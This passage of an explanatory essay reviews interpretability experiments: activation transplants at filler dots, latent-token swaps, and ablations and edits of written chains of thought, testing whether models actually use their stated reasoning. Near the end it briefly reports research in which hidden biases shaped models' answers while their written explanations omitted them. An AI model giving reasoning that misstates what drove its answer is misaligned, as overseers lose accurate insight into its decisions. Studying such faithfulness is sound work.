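Full swaps might be rare for several reasons, even if the dots matter. The target's question stays in the prompt, and at layer 40 it still gets 3% to 4% of the answer position's attention, compared with 18% for a hundred dots. DeepSeek V3 can also answer many of the one-fact questions without dots, so it has another way to find the fact. And because the edit came after the model had processed both prompts, tokens between the dots and the answer probably still carried information from the original dots.

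The full-swap rate rose to 22% when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. This fits the idea that the transplanted information competes with what the model can get from the target question. *CALR* controls for such competition in its latent-reasoning model by withholding the question from the part of the model that produces the answer, while keeping the latent tokens computed from that question.

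### Which dots carry the number

Questions about two atomic numbers allow a more precise test, because the numbers tend to be decodable at different dots. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers. They selected the 12 of 53 filler positions where, at one or more layers, the first atomic number was the top numeric token in more than 15% of problems. They then paired questions that had different first elements but the same second one, and did the reverse for the second number.

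| Positions transplanted | Rise in the donor answer's rank | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|
| First number: all 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First number: 12 selected | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First number: other 41 | 12 places | 0% |
| Second number: all 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second number: 16 selected | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second number: other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

The 12 selected positions make up less than a quarter of the filler but recover 65/70, or 93%, of the shift for the first number. Here, decoding identified positions that the model uses. The selected dots probably hold the first number rather than the sum, because the first number decoded most strongly early in the filler, while the sum was decodable mainly just before the answer.

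Copying activations at the other 41 positions doesn't control for general damage. Both questions in a pair have the same second element, so dots that hold only that element's atomic number have nearly the same activations in both runs, and copying them changes very little. The researchers also selected the 41 for showing little sign of the first number. Random sets of 12 would have been a more neutral comparison. Stricter thresholds of 20% and 30% selected fewer dots and gave weaker localisation, which suggests the model spreads each number over several positions.

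### A transplant that changes little

Transplants can also show that latent tokens carry little information about the problem. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) copied whole sequences of latent tokens from one problem to another. This changed only 2.5% of answers, while removing the latent tokens changed 10.7%. The transplant lowered the log-probability of the target answer by 0.05, a drop of about 5% in its probability.

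Chang and colleagues nevertheless call this "plan transfer". Their evidence that the latent tokens moved the model towards the donor's answer is a directional score of 48.3%, compared with 30.0% when they transplanted written reasoning. If the score is the share of problems in which the donor's answer became more likely, chance alone would give about 50%. If it covers only answers that changed, it describes about 1.2% of all problems. Neither reading supports a strong claim that plans were transferred. A simpler explanation is that the model needs latent tokens of a familiar kind but can usually answer even when they come from another problem.

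Latent tokens in other models do transfer information. Aswal and colleagues also used a transplant in their causal tracing of a GPT-2 version of Coconut that they trained. The transplant moved the model's output well towards the donor's on arithmetic, but hardly at all on the graph task.

### Swapping states in a small transformer

The strongest donor-specific effects come from a much smaller model. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used CODI's method to train a transformer with three layers and six latent steps on a simple arithmetic task. Given three inputs, the model has to work out

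s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1

answer = s₂ × x₃ + 1

where each result is the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 3, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 40. For 2, 5 and 3, s₂ is 11 and the answer is 34. A state-swap copies the activations at one position from the second run into the first and tests whether the answer changes from 40 to 34.

Swaps at the first latent step changed 97.5% of answers, and 80.1% of all pairs produced the donor's answer. At the second step, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%. By the fifth step, swaps almost never produced the donor's answer. With fifty possible answers, general damage would rarely produce the donor's, so the early steps clearly carry information that determines the result.

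The two problems in each pair have the same x₃, so these swaps alone can't show whether the latent steps hold s₂ or the finished answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers corrupted x₃ in the prompt, then copied clean activations back in at the latent steps, and accuracy didn't recover at all. Copying them in at the answer position after the second layer restored accuracy completely. The latent steps therefore don't seem to carry x₃, and without it they can't hold the finished answer.

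### Carrying a value and computing it

The swap had its largest effect at the start marker, which comes after the inputs and before the first latent step. A probe could already decode s₂ there. This suggests that the model had computed s₂ before it used any latent steps.

An attention experiment on the same model shows how s₂ reaches the answer. When the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to both markers and all six latent steps, accuracy fell to 3.8% on problems that the model normally solves. The inputs were still readable, so the model couldn't simply redo the calculation at the answer position. They then made one position readable at a time:

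| Position | Donor's answer after a swap | Accuracy when it is the only readable one |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

Changing the start marker usually changes the answer, but the answer position gets almost nothing useful from the marker directly, so the early latent steps must be passing the value on. They may also put it into a form that the answer position can read, but they don't seem to perform either of the problem's two calculations. Someone who looked only at the swaps at the latent steps could easily have concluded that the model computes s₂ there.

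The table also shows that a position can hold useful information even when swapping it has little effect. The fifth latent step can support 47% accuracy by itself, but swapping it has almost no effect because the answer position can still read s₂ from earlier steps. Swapping the fifth step leaves those earlier copies unchanged, whereas swapping the first can also change the later copies, because the model recomputes them.

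A version of the task with one more input gives better evidence of computation after the prompt. It requires two intermediate results, s₂ and s₃, and s₃ was most decodable near the end marker. When the researchers corrupted x₃, which the model needs for s₃, copying clean activations back also worked best at that marker. Both results fit a model that carries s₂ through the latent steps and then combines it with x₃. Most of the trained models showed this pattern, but in some, only s₃ was decodable. With four or more calculations before the answer, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were decodable.

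It's also unclear whether DeepSeek V3 retrieves facts at the dots or only stores them there. Without filler, the two atomic numbers were only weakly decodable at the end of the question and at the answer position. This suggests that the dots help with retrieval, but the model may already have retrieved the numbers at the elements' names, as Meng and colleagues' causal tracing would predict. One could test this by letting the dots attend to an element's name only in layers before its atomic number becomes decodable at the name. If the number were still decodable at the dots, the model would probably have retrieved it there.

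### Tasks and models that transplants leave out

A transplant needs two problems that differ in a value the experimenter can name and that leads to a predictable answer. Brauer and colleagues chose their tasks for this reason, and kept only facts that the model could usually recall when asked directly. Much reasoning has no such value. When a model weighs several considerations or rules out a strategy, it's hard to predict which answer a transplant should produce. A missing donor effect in such a task may mean only that the experimenter looked for the wrong change.

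The transplants used a compressed version of DeepSeek V3 that stores most weights in 4 bits. The compressed model still benefited from filler, and the logit-lens results for two atomic numbers were similar at the model's original 8-bit precision. But the rank shifts and full-swap rates come from the compressed model and might differ somewhat in the original.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found that dividing by a prime such as 41, instead of 50, sharply lowered the small transformer's accuracy on long problems and removed the intermediate results from its latent steps. With 50, the model can forget part of the history because some calculations map several earlier values to the same result, whereas with a prime every earlier value can still affect the answer. The same architecture may therefore use its latent steps in a way that resembles step-by-step reasoning on one task but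 not on a closely related one.

### When a model reasons at a position

To say that a model reasons at a position, an experimenter should show that it produces a new result there from information it receives. Four findings together would make a strong case:

- Blocking the position from reading the necessary inputs prevents the result from appearing there.
- The result isn't already available at an earlier position.
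- Later positions use the result, and overwriting it lowers accuracy by more than matched controls do.
- Changing one input changes the result in the way that the calculation predicts.

The existing transplants support the narrower claim that DeepSeek V3 uses facts stored at the dots and that the small transformer uses s₂ at its early latent steps. Other results hint at a stronger claim for DeepSeek V3. When it adds two atomic numbers correctly, the logit lens shows the sum in late layers just before the answer. When it gets the answer wrong, the two numbers are still decodable but the sum is missing. On the equations, however, the intermediate results appear across the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answers without filler. Brauer and colleagues conclude that this looks more like the model's usual single pass spread over extra positions than like a written derivation,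 although they base this on a visual comparison for one task.

A transplant could test whether the model does the addition at the dots. Suppose the target question is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, 74 + 6, and the donor question is gold plus oxygen, 79 + 8. The experimenter copies the activations at the donor's early dots, which should hold the first number, into the target run and lets the model recompute the later dots. If 87 appears at the late dots, the early dots were probably carrying the donor's finished sum. If 85 appears, the model must have combined gold's 79 with carbon's 6, because neither original question has that answer. Blocking the late dots from reading the early ones should then make the 85 disappear.

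## Applying the test to written chains of thought

Every dot in the Mozart prompt has the same text, so anything about Mozart that a dot contributes must be in its activations. A sentence of written reasoning also contributes through its words, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. Later sentences often restate earlier results, so a number removed from one place may still appear in another. If the model continues writing after the ablation, it may produce the missing step again. The reasoning usually ends with the answer, which the model can copy without using anything before it.

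### Four interventions on one short trace

Suppose the question is "A shop has 4 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 9 pencils. How many are left?", and the model writes this trace, meaning the full text of its reasoning:

1. There are 4 × 12 = 48 pencils.
2. After the sale there are 48 − 9 = 39.
3. So 39 pencils are left.

An experimenter can test whether the answer depends on sentence 1 in four ways:

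| Intervention on sentence 1 | What the model can still use | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite its activations at every layer and keep the text | The question and the later sentences | Does the answer need anything the model stored at these positions? |
| Replace its text with padding | The same, plus anything it computes at the padding | Does the answer need what the sentence says? |
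| Block all later attention to it | The question and the later sentences | Which later tokens change when they can't read the sentence? |
| Cut the trace before it and regenerate | The question | Does writing this sentence change where the reasoning ends up? |

If sentences 2 and 3 stay, the first three interventions will probably all leave the answer at 39, because sentence 3 contains it. To learn anything about sentence 1, the experimenter has to remove the later sentences and ask for the answer immediately. The model then only has to subtract 9 from 48 if sentence 1 is intact, but without that sentence it has to do both calculations before it writes the first digit.

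Padding can give a different result from overwriting every layer or blocking attention. If a chain of thought includes 4 × 12 = 48, padding removes the 48 but leaves positions where the model may do the multiplication again. Overwriting every layer or blocking attention to those positions prevents this. Such recomputation seemed a minor worry in 2023, when Lanham and colleagues found that replacing written reasoning with dots gave models no benefit. But some newer models, such as DeepSeek V3, do gain from filler tokens.

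Regeneration can give a different result from all three. If sentence 1 is cut, the model will almost always write "4 × 12 = 48" again, so the cut has no effect on the final answer, although blocking attention to the sentence may greatly change the prediction of the next one. A planning sentence such as "First count all the pencils" could show the opposite pattern. Once the model has counted them, later tokens probably attend little to the plan, but a different plan might have led to a different answer.

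### Copying the last number

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) measured how much small models rely on the final number in their reasoning. Versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 1 to 2 billion parameters first wrote out solutions to GSM8K problems. Liu then edited the numbers in the traces that had led to right answers, added a marker prompting for the answer, and let the model finish.

With every intermediate number wrong but the right answer still in the text, Qwen scored 100% and Llama 99%. Gemma scored 58%, close to the 60% it reached with its own unedited reasoning, which fitted badly with the format of the test. Further conditions changed the end of the trace:

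| Reasoning the model was given | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Every number wrong | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Steps right, final answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Steps right, cut before the final answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a closing sentence with no number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

Correct steps made almost no difference when a wrong answer followed them. When Liu removed the wrong answer, Qwen's accuracy rose by 32 points, so the model could sometimes finish the calculation from the same steps. About three quarters of the recovered problems needed only one more operation. An experimenter who ablates the steps but leaves the final number will therefore see little effect, even if the model could use those steps.

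The order of the steps also matters little as long as the answer comes last. Shuffling all the sentences lowered accuracy, but keeping the answer sentence at the end recovered 99% of that loss in Qwen and 93% in Llama. On a logic puzzle with letter answers, where there is no number to copy, shuffling lowered accuracy much more.

The shortcut that Liu calls positional also depends on the words around the number. When the inserted text said "the answer is" followed by a wrong number, Qwen and Llama gave that number in 89% and 88% of cases. With a bare number the rates were 45% and 26%, and after "Note:" they were 21% and 34%. Inserting a sentence with no number lowered Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 78% and Llama's by less than half a percentage point, so inserted text lowers Qwen's accuracy somewhat even without a number to copy.

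Larger models gave the inserted wrong number less often. Qwen 7B gave it in about 10% of cases, and Llama 8B in 5% to 32%, depending on how Liu chose the number. Both models still depended on the right answer appearing in the chain of thought. When the intermediate numbers were wrong, including the right answer raised accuracy by 94 points for Qwen 7B and 80 for Llama 8B.

When the small models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in their reasoning 96% to 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu counts this as evidence of copying, but a model that had worked out a wrong answer step by step would also repeat it at the end. The edited traces are stronger evidence. They show how the models read an answer from finished text, and Liu makes no claim about how the models first arrived at the number.

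### Padding the reasoning of a driving model

The padding ablation in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* runs into the same problem. The study trained a model with 7 billion parameters to look at a camera image, write its reasoning and give a driving decision. The reasoning often ends by stating the decision, such as "turn right". The contribution of the reasoning is

contribution = log P(right decision, with the reasoning) − log P(right decision, with padding)

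The study used padding rather than deletion to keep the reasoning section of the input the same length, though padding may also do general damage, as it did in the chess model.

The average contribution was 1.81 for navigation decisions and 0.09 for planning a path as a series of points. If the logarithms are natural, the reasoning made the right decision about six times as probable (e^1.81 ≈ 6.1) and the right path about 9% more probable.

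Two edits to the text help explain the large effect on navigation. Giving the model a fixed trace that didn't match the scene cut its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 72.1% to 11.8%. Keeping the model's own trace but randomly inverting its direction words cut the score to 16.8%. The study infers that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning, which seems right. Inverting only the final stated decision would show whether the earlier description of the scene also matters.

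Although the decision depended strongly on the reasoning, the reasoning didn't improve it. A version trained without any written reasoning scored 73.5%, and a version that decided first and explained afterwards scored 74.5%. (The study gives the reasoning in that last version a contribution of zero, which the order guarantees, because a decision can't depend on text that comes after it.)

Two models with the same output format and nearly the same accuracy relied on their written reasoning to very different degrees, depending on how they were trained. The model trained on an equal mixture of the two orders scored 71.7% when it reasoned first, but its reasoning contributed only 0.31, which makes the right decision about 1.4 times as probable. These figures are hard for others to check because the driving data are private.

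### Changing the activations where the answer is stated

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, edited activations instead of text. They studied three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They asked the models questions in pairs, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon.

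Two traces rarely line up token for token, so the researchers padded them to the same length and put the same kind of concluding phrase at the same positions in both. They then copied the residual stream from one run into the other, one token and one layer at a time. They measured the effect as a logit difference, scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means the logits favor the other answer as strongly as they do in the other run.

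In the paper's main example, copying the token that differs between the two conclusions moved the measure by up to about 0.5. If the original preferences are equally strong, for example +4 and −4, 0.5 corresponds to a logit difference of zero, a tie. That is a large effect for one position, but Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate it when they call it "highly effective in flipping the answer".

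The effect at the reasoning token faded in the middle layers, and copying the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect at about the same depth. This suggests that the model moves the stated answer to the answer position in those layers. The effect was larger when the concluding phrase used the same format as the final answer, which the researchers suggest may be due to attention heads that continue repeated patterns. These results are good evidence that the models use the conclusion of their reasoning, but the experiment doesn't test whether they use the steps leading up to it.

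### Blocking a sentence or writing it again

*Thought Anchors* applied attention blocking and regeneration to the same traces. It used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters and ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. The study included one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

To measure a sentence's importance by regeneration, they produced 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the final answers. If the model writes much the same sentence again, the comparison says little about its importance. They therefore kept only the continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning:

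importance of S = KL divergence between the answers after a different sentence and the answers after S

The researchers also tried a simpler measure, in which they stopped the trace after each sentence and forced the model to answer. Calculations mattered most by this measure, while plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations when measured by regeneration. The two results are compatible, because a model usually carries out a calculation once its plan calls for one.

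In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first leads towards 20, since each of the five digits takes four bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model states a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point doesn't show this rise, because the model hasn't yet carried out the plan.

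If the model writes the same sentence again in 95 of 100 continuations, the filter for different meanings leaves only five, and a KL divergence estimated from five answers is very noisy. Regeneration is therefore least reliable for the steps that a model would almost always write again.

For the blocking test, the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, at every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. *Thought Anchors* describes this as a direct effect. However, the sentences in between also lose access to the blocked sentence, so their activations change and can affect later predictions, even though their wording stays fixed.

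The two methods agreed weakly about which sentences affect which later ones. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. A correlation of 0.20 means that the two rankings share about 4% of their variation. *Thought Anchors* calls these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and that regeneration is noisy. The correlations suggest that the methods partly measure the same thing, but they are too low for one method to validate the other. The paper also acknowledges that blocking attention pushes the model into unfamiliar states, and that a later sentence may have several sufficient causes.

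### When the model corrects the edit

Putting an error into a trace can change how the model uses the rest of it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights reasoning model, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 traces in a fixed format based on the model's own style. A typical step is "511 + 30 = 541". If they change 511 to 611, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641.

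On average, the model's next output followed the edit in 39.3% of cases. Even at the last step, where the model only has to copy the finished sum, it gave the edited sum about half the time and the original sum the other half. This model therefore copies much less reliably than the small models Liu studied.

Kang and colleagues then let the model keep writing after the edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the other 23.3%, it reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, either by ignoring it or by inventing a step that cancelled it out. When a language model labelled all 3,072 continuations, the three shares were 66.6%, 11.7% and 21.7%. Most continuations explicitly corrected the error, so counting only wrong answers would understate how much the edited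 steps mattered.

An open correction is hard to interpret. The model may have checked the sum and found the mistake, or it may already have had the right total and changed the text to match it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

They also made the edit inside the network by copying activations from an edited run, one layer at a time. For the second addition, edits in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while edits in earlier or later layers mostly left the original. A simple explanation for the late layers is that later positions have already read the number. For the early layers, Kang and colleagues suggest that the model detects the inconsistency and stops relying on the edited number. This is plausible, but an activation from a middle layer may also carry more information than the changed digit.

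Inserting an error may measure how a model responds to a faulty step, which may differ from how it uses a correct one. Padding and mean ablation avoid putting a false statement in the trace, though they can create activations unlike those the model normally produces. Using both kinds of edit would show whether the test's conclusion depends on the inserted error.

### One hidden state in a fresh run

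*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tests sufficiency. A model answered each of 1,319 GSM8K questions twice, once with written steps and once with an instruction to give only the answer. The residual stream from a single token of the written steps was then copied into the last prompt position of the answer-only run, at the same layer, and the model continued from there.

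| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems where at least one copied state gave the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row counts a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. The study tried every token at about half the layers, so a 150-token solution in Llama, which has 32 layers, gives some 2,400 attempts. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99% of problems. Real attempts aren't independent, but we can still infer little about a typical hidden state from the high figure in this row.

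The average success rate is more informative. In Llama it ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the layer, compared with 8.7% for direct answers. As a control, the study replaced the states that had worked with random vectors of the same length, which still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time. The real states score 100% here because the study selected them for having worked. A fairer control would try as many random vectors as real states on every problem and count how often at least one succeeds.

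The copied state may also work by making the model reason, without containing any part of the solution. The question is still in the prompt, so a model that starts writing out steps can solve it from scratch. In Llama, 62.5% of the continuations with full written steps were right, compared with 10.8% of those that gave only a final answer. States from the first quarter of the trace worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22%), although the first quarter contains less of the solution. States from verbs worked in 42% of attempts, while those from numbers used in a calculation worked in 13%. The study presents this as evidence that language tokens encode richer information for solving the task, but a general cue to work step by step would produce the same pattern. Such a cue could also explain why states from failed traces sometimes lead to the right answer.

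Copying states from another question's reasoning would help separate the two explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) reports a control of this kind, using the outputs of attention heads in a model with half a billion parameters. Activations from a different question still moved the output towards what the model produces after written reasoning, though less than activations from the same question. Random activations didn't. At least in that small model, then, part of what written reasoning adds isn't specific to the problem.

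Limiting the continuation to fewer than 25 tokens gives a stricter test of whether a state contains the answer, because the model has little room to work through the problem. Under this limit, states from the last quarter of the trace did best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer.

### Dependence and faithfulness

Written reasoning is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Ablation instead tests whether the answer changes when the text or its activations change.

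Suppose the model remembers the answer to the pencil question, 39, from training. It writes three sentences that lead to 39, then copies the answer from sentence 3. Changing sentence 3 changes the answer, so the answer depends on the text, but the model didn't use the multiplication in sentence 1 to find it. Similarly, the driving model turns the other way when its direction words are changed, but this doesn't show that the exit sign it mentions was the reason it first wrote "right".

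The real reason for an answer may not appear in the written chain of thought. Dura and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which biased or misleading features of the input influenced models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. An answer can still depend fully on such an explanation, because the hidden influence may affect the answer through the explanation.

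A written sentence can also be faithful even though the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, a model may multiply 4 by 12 while reading the question and then write "48" as an accurate report of what it did. If the 48 is still available at the question's token positions, ablating the sentence won't change the answer.

A change with a predictable result gives better evidence about the reasoning the text describes. The experimenter can change the 48 in sentence 1 to 50 and remove everything after it. If the model answers 41, it has subtracted 9 from the written number, which is the step sentence 2 described. Kang and colleagues' edits work the same way, and the 39.3% of cases in which the model followed them support the written account of those steps. This evidence concerns how one step leads to the next, but it doesn't show how the model does the subtraction itself.

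### Why easy problems say little about hard ones

A model can ignore its written steps on a problem that it can solve without them. Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because the model might be able to do it with or without written steps. They say that a harder task would require the steps, but they didn't test one. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gets 8.7% right when it answers directly and 84.6% with written steps, so it solves most of those problems only when it writes something out. A null result on the pencil question would not show whether the model depends on its written steps for those problems.

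How hard a problem is depends on the model. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* compared models from different stages of training, using the same architecture and navigation task. Written reasoning raised the F1 score from 63.7% to 68.9% at the earliest stage but lowered it from 73.5% to 72.1% at the last. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by about 10% in the distilled models and about 5% in the full R1.

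The experimenter should first measure accuracy without written reasoning, then report the ablation separately for problems that the model can and can't solve that way. Sorting the problems takes several runs, because a model may fail an easy problem by chance. Those runs should be separate from the ones that measure the ablation. Grouping problems by the number of operations they need also helps. If overwriting the first step doesn't change accuracy on two-step problems but lowers it by 40 points on six-step problems, a test set with 90% two-step and 10% six-step problems would show an average drop of only 4 points.
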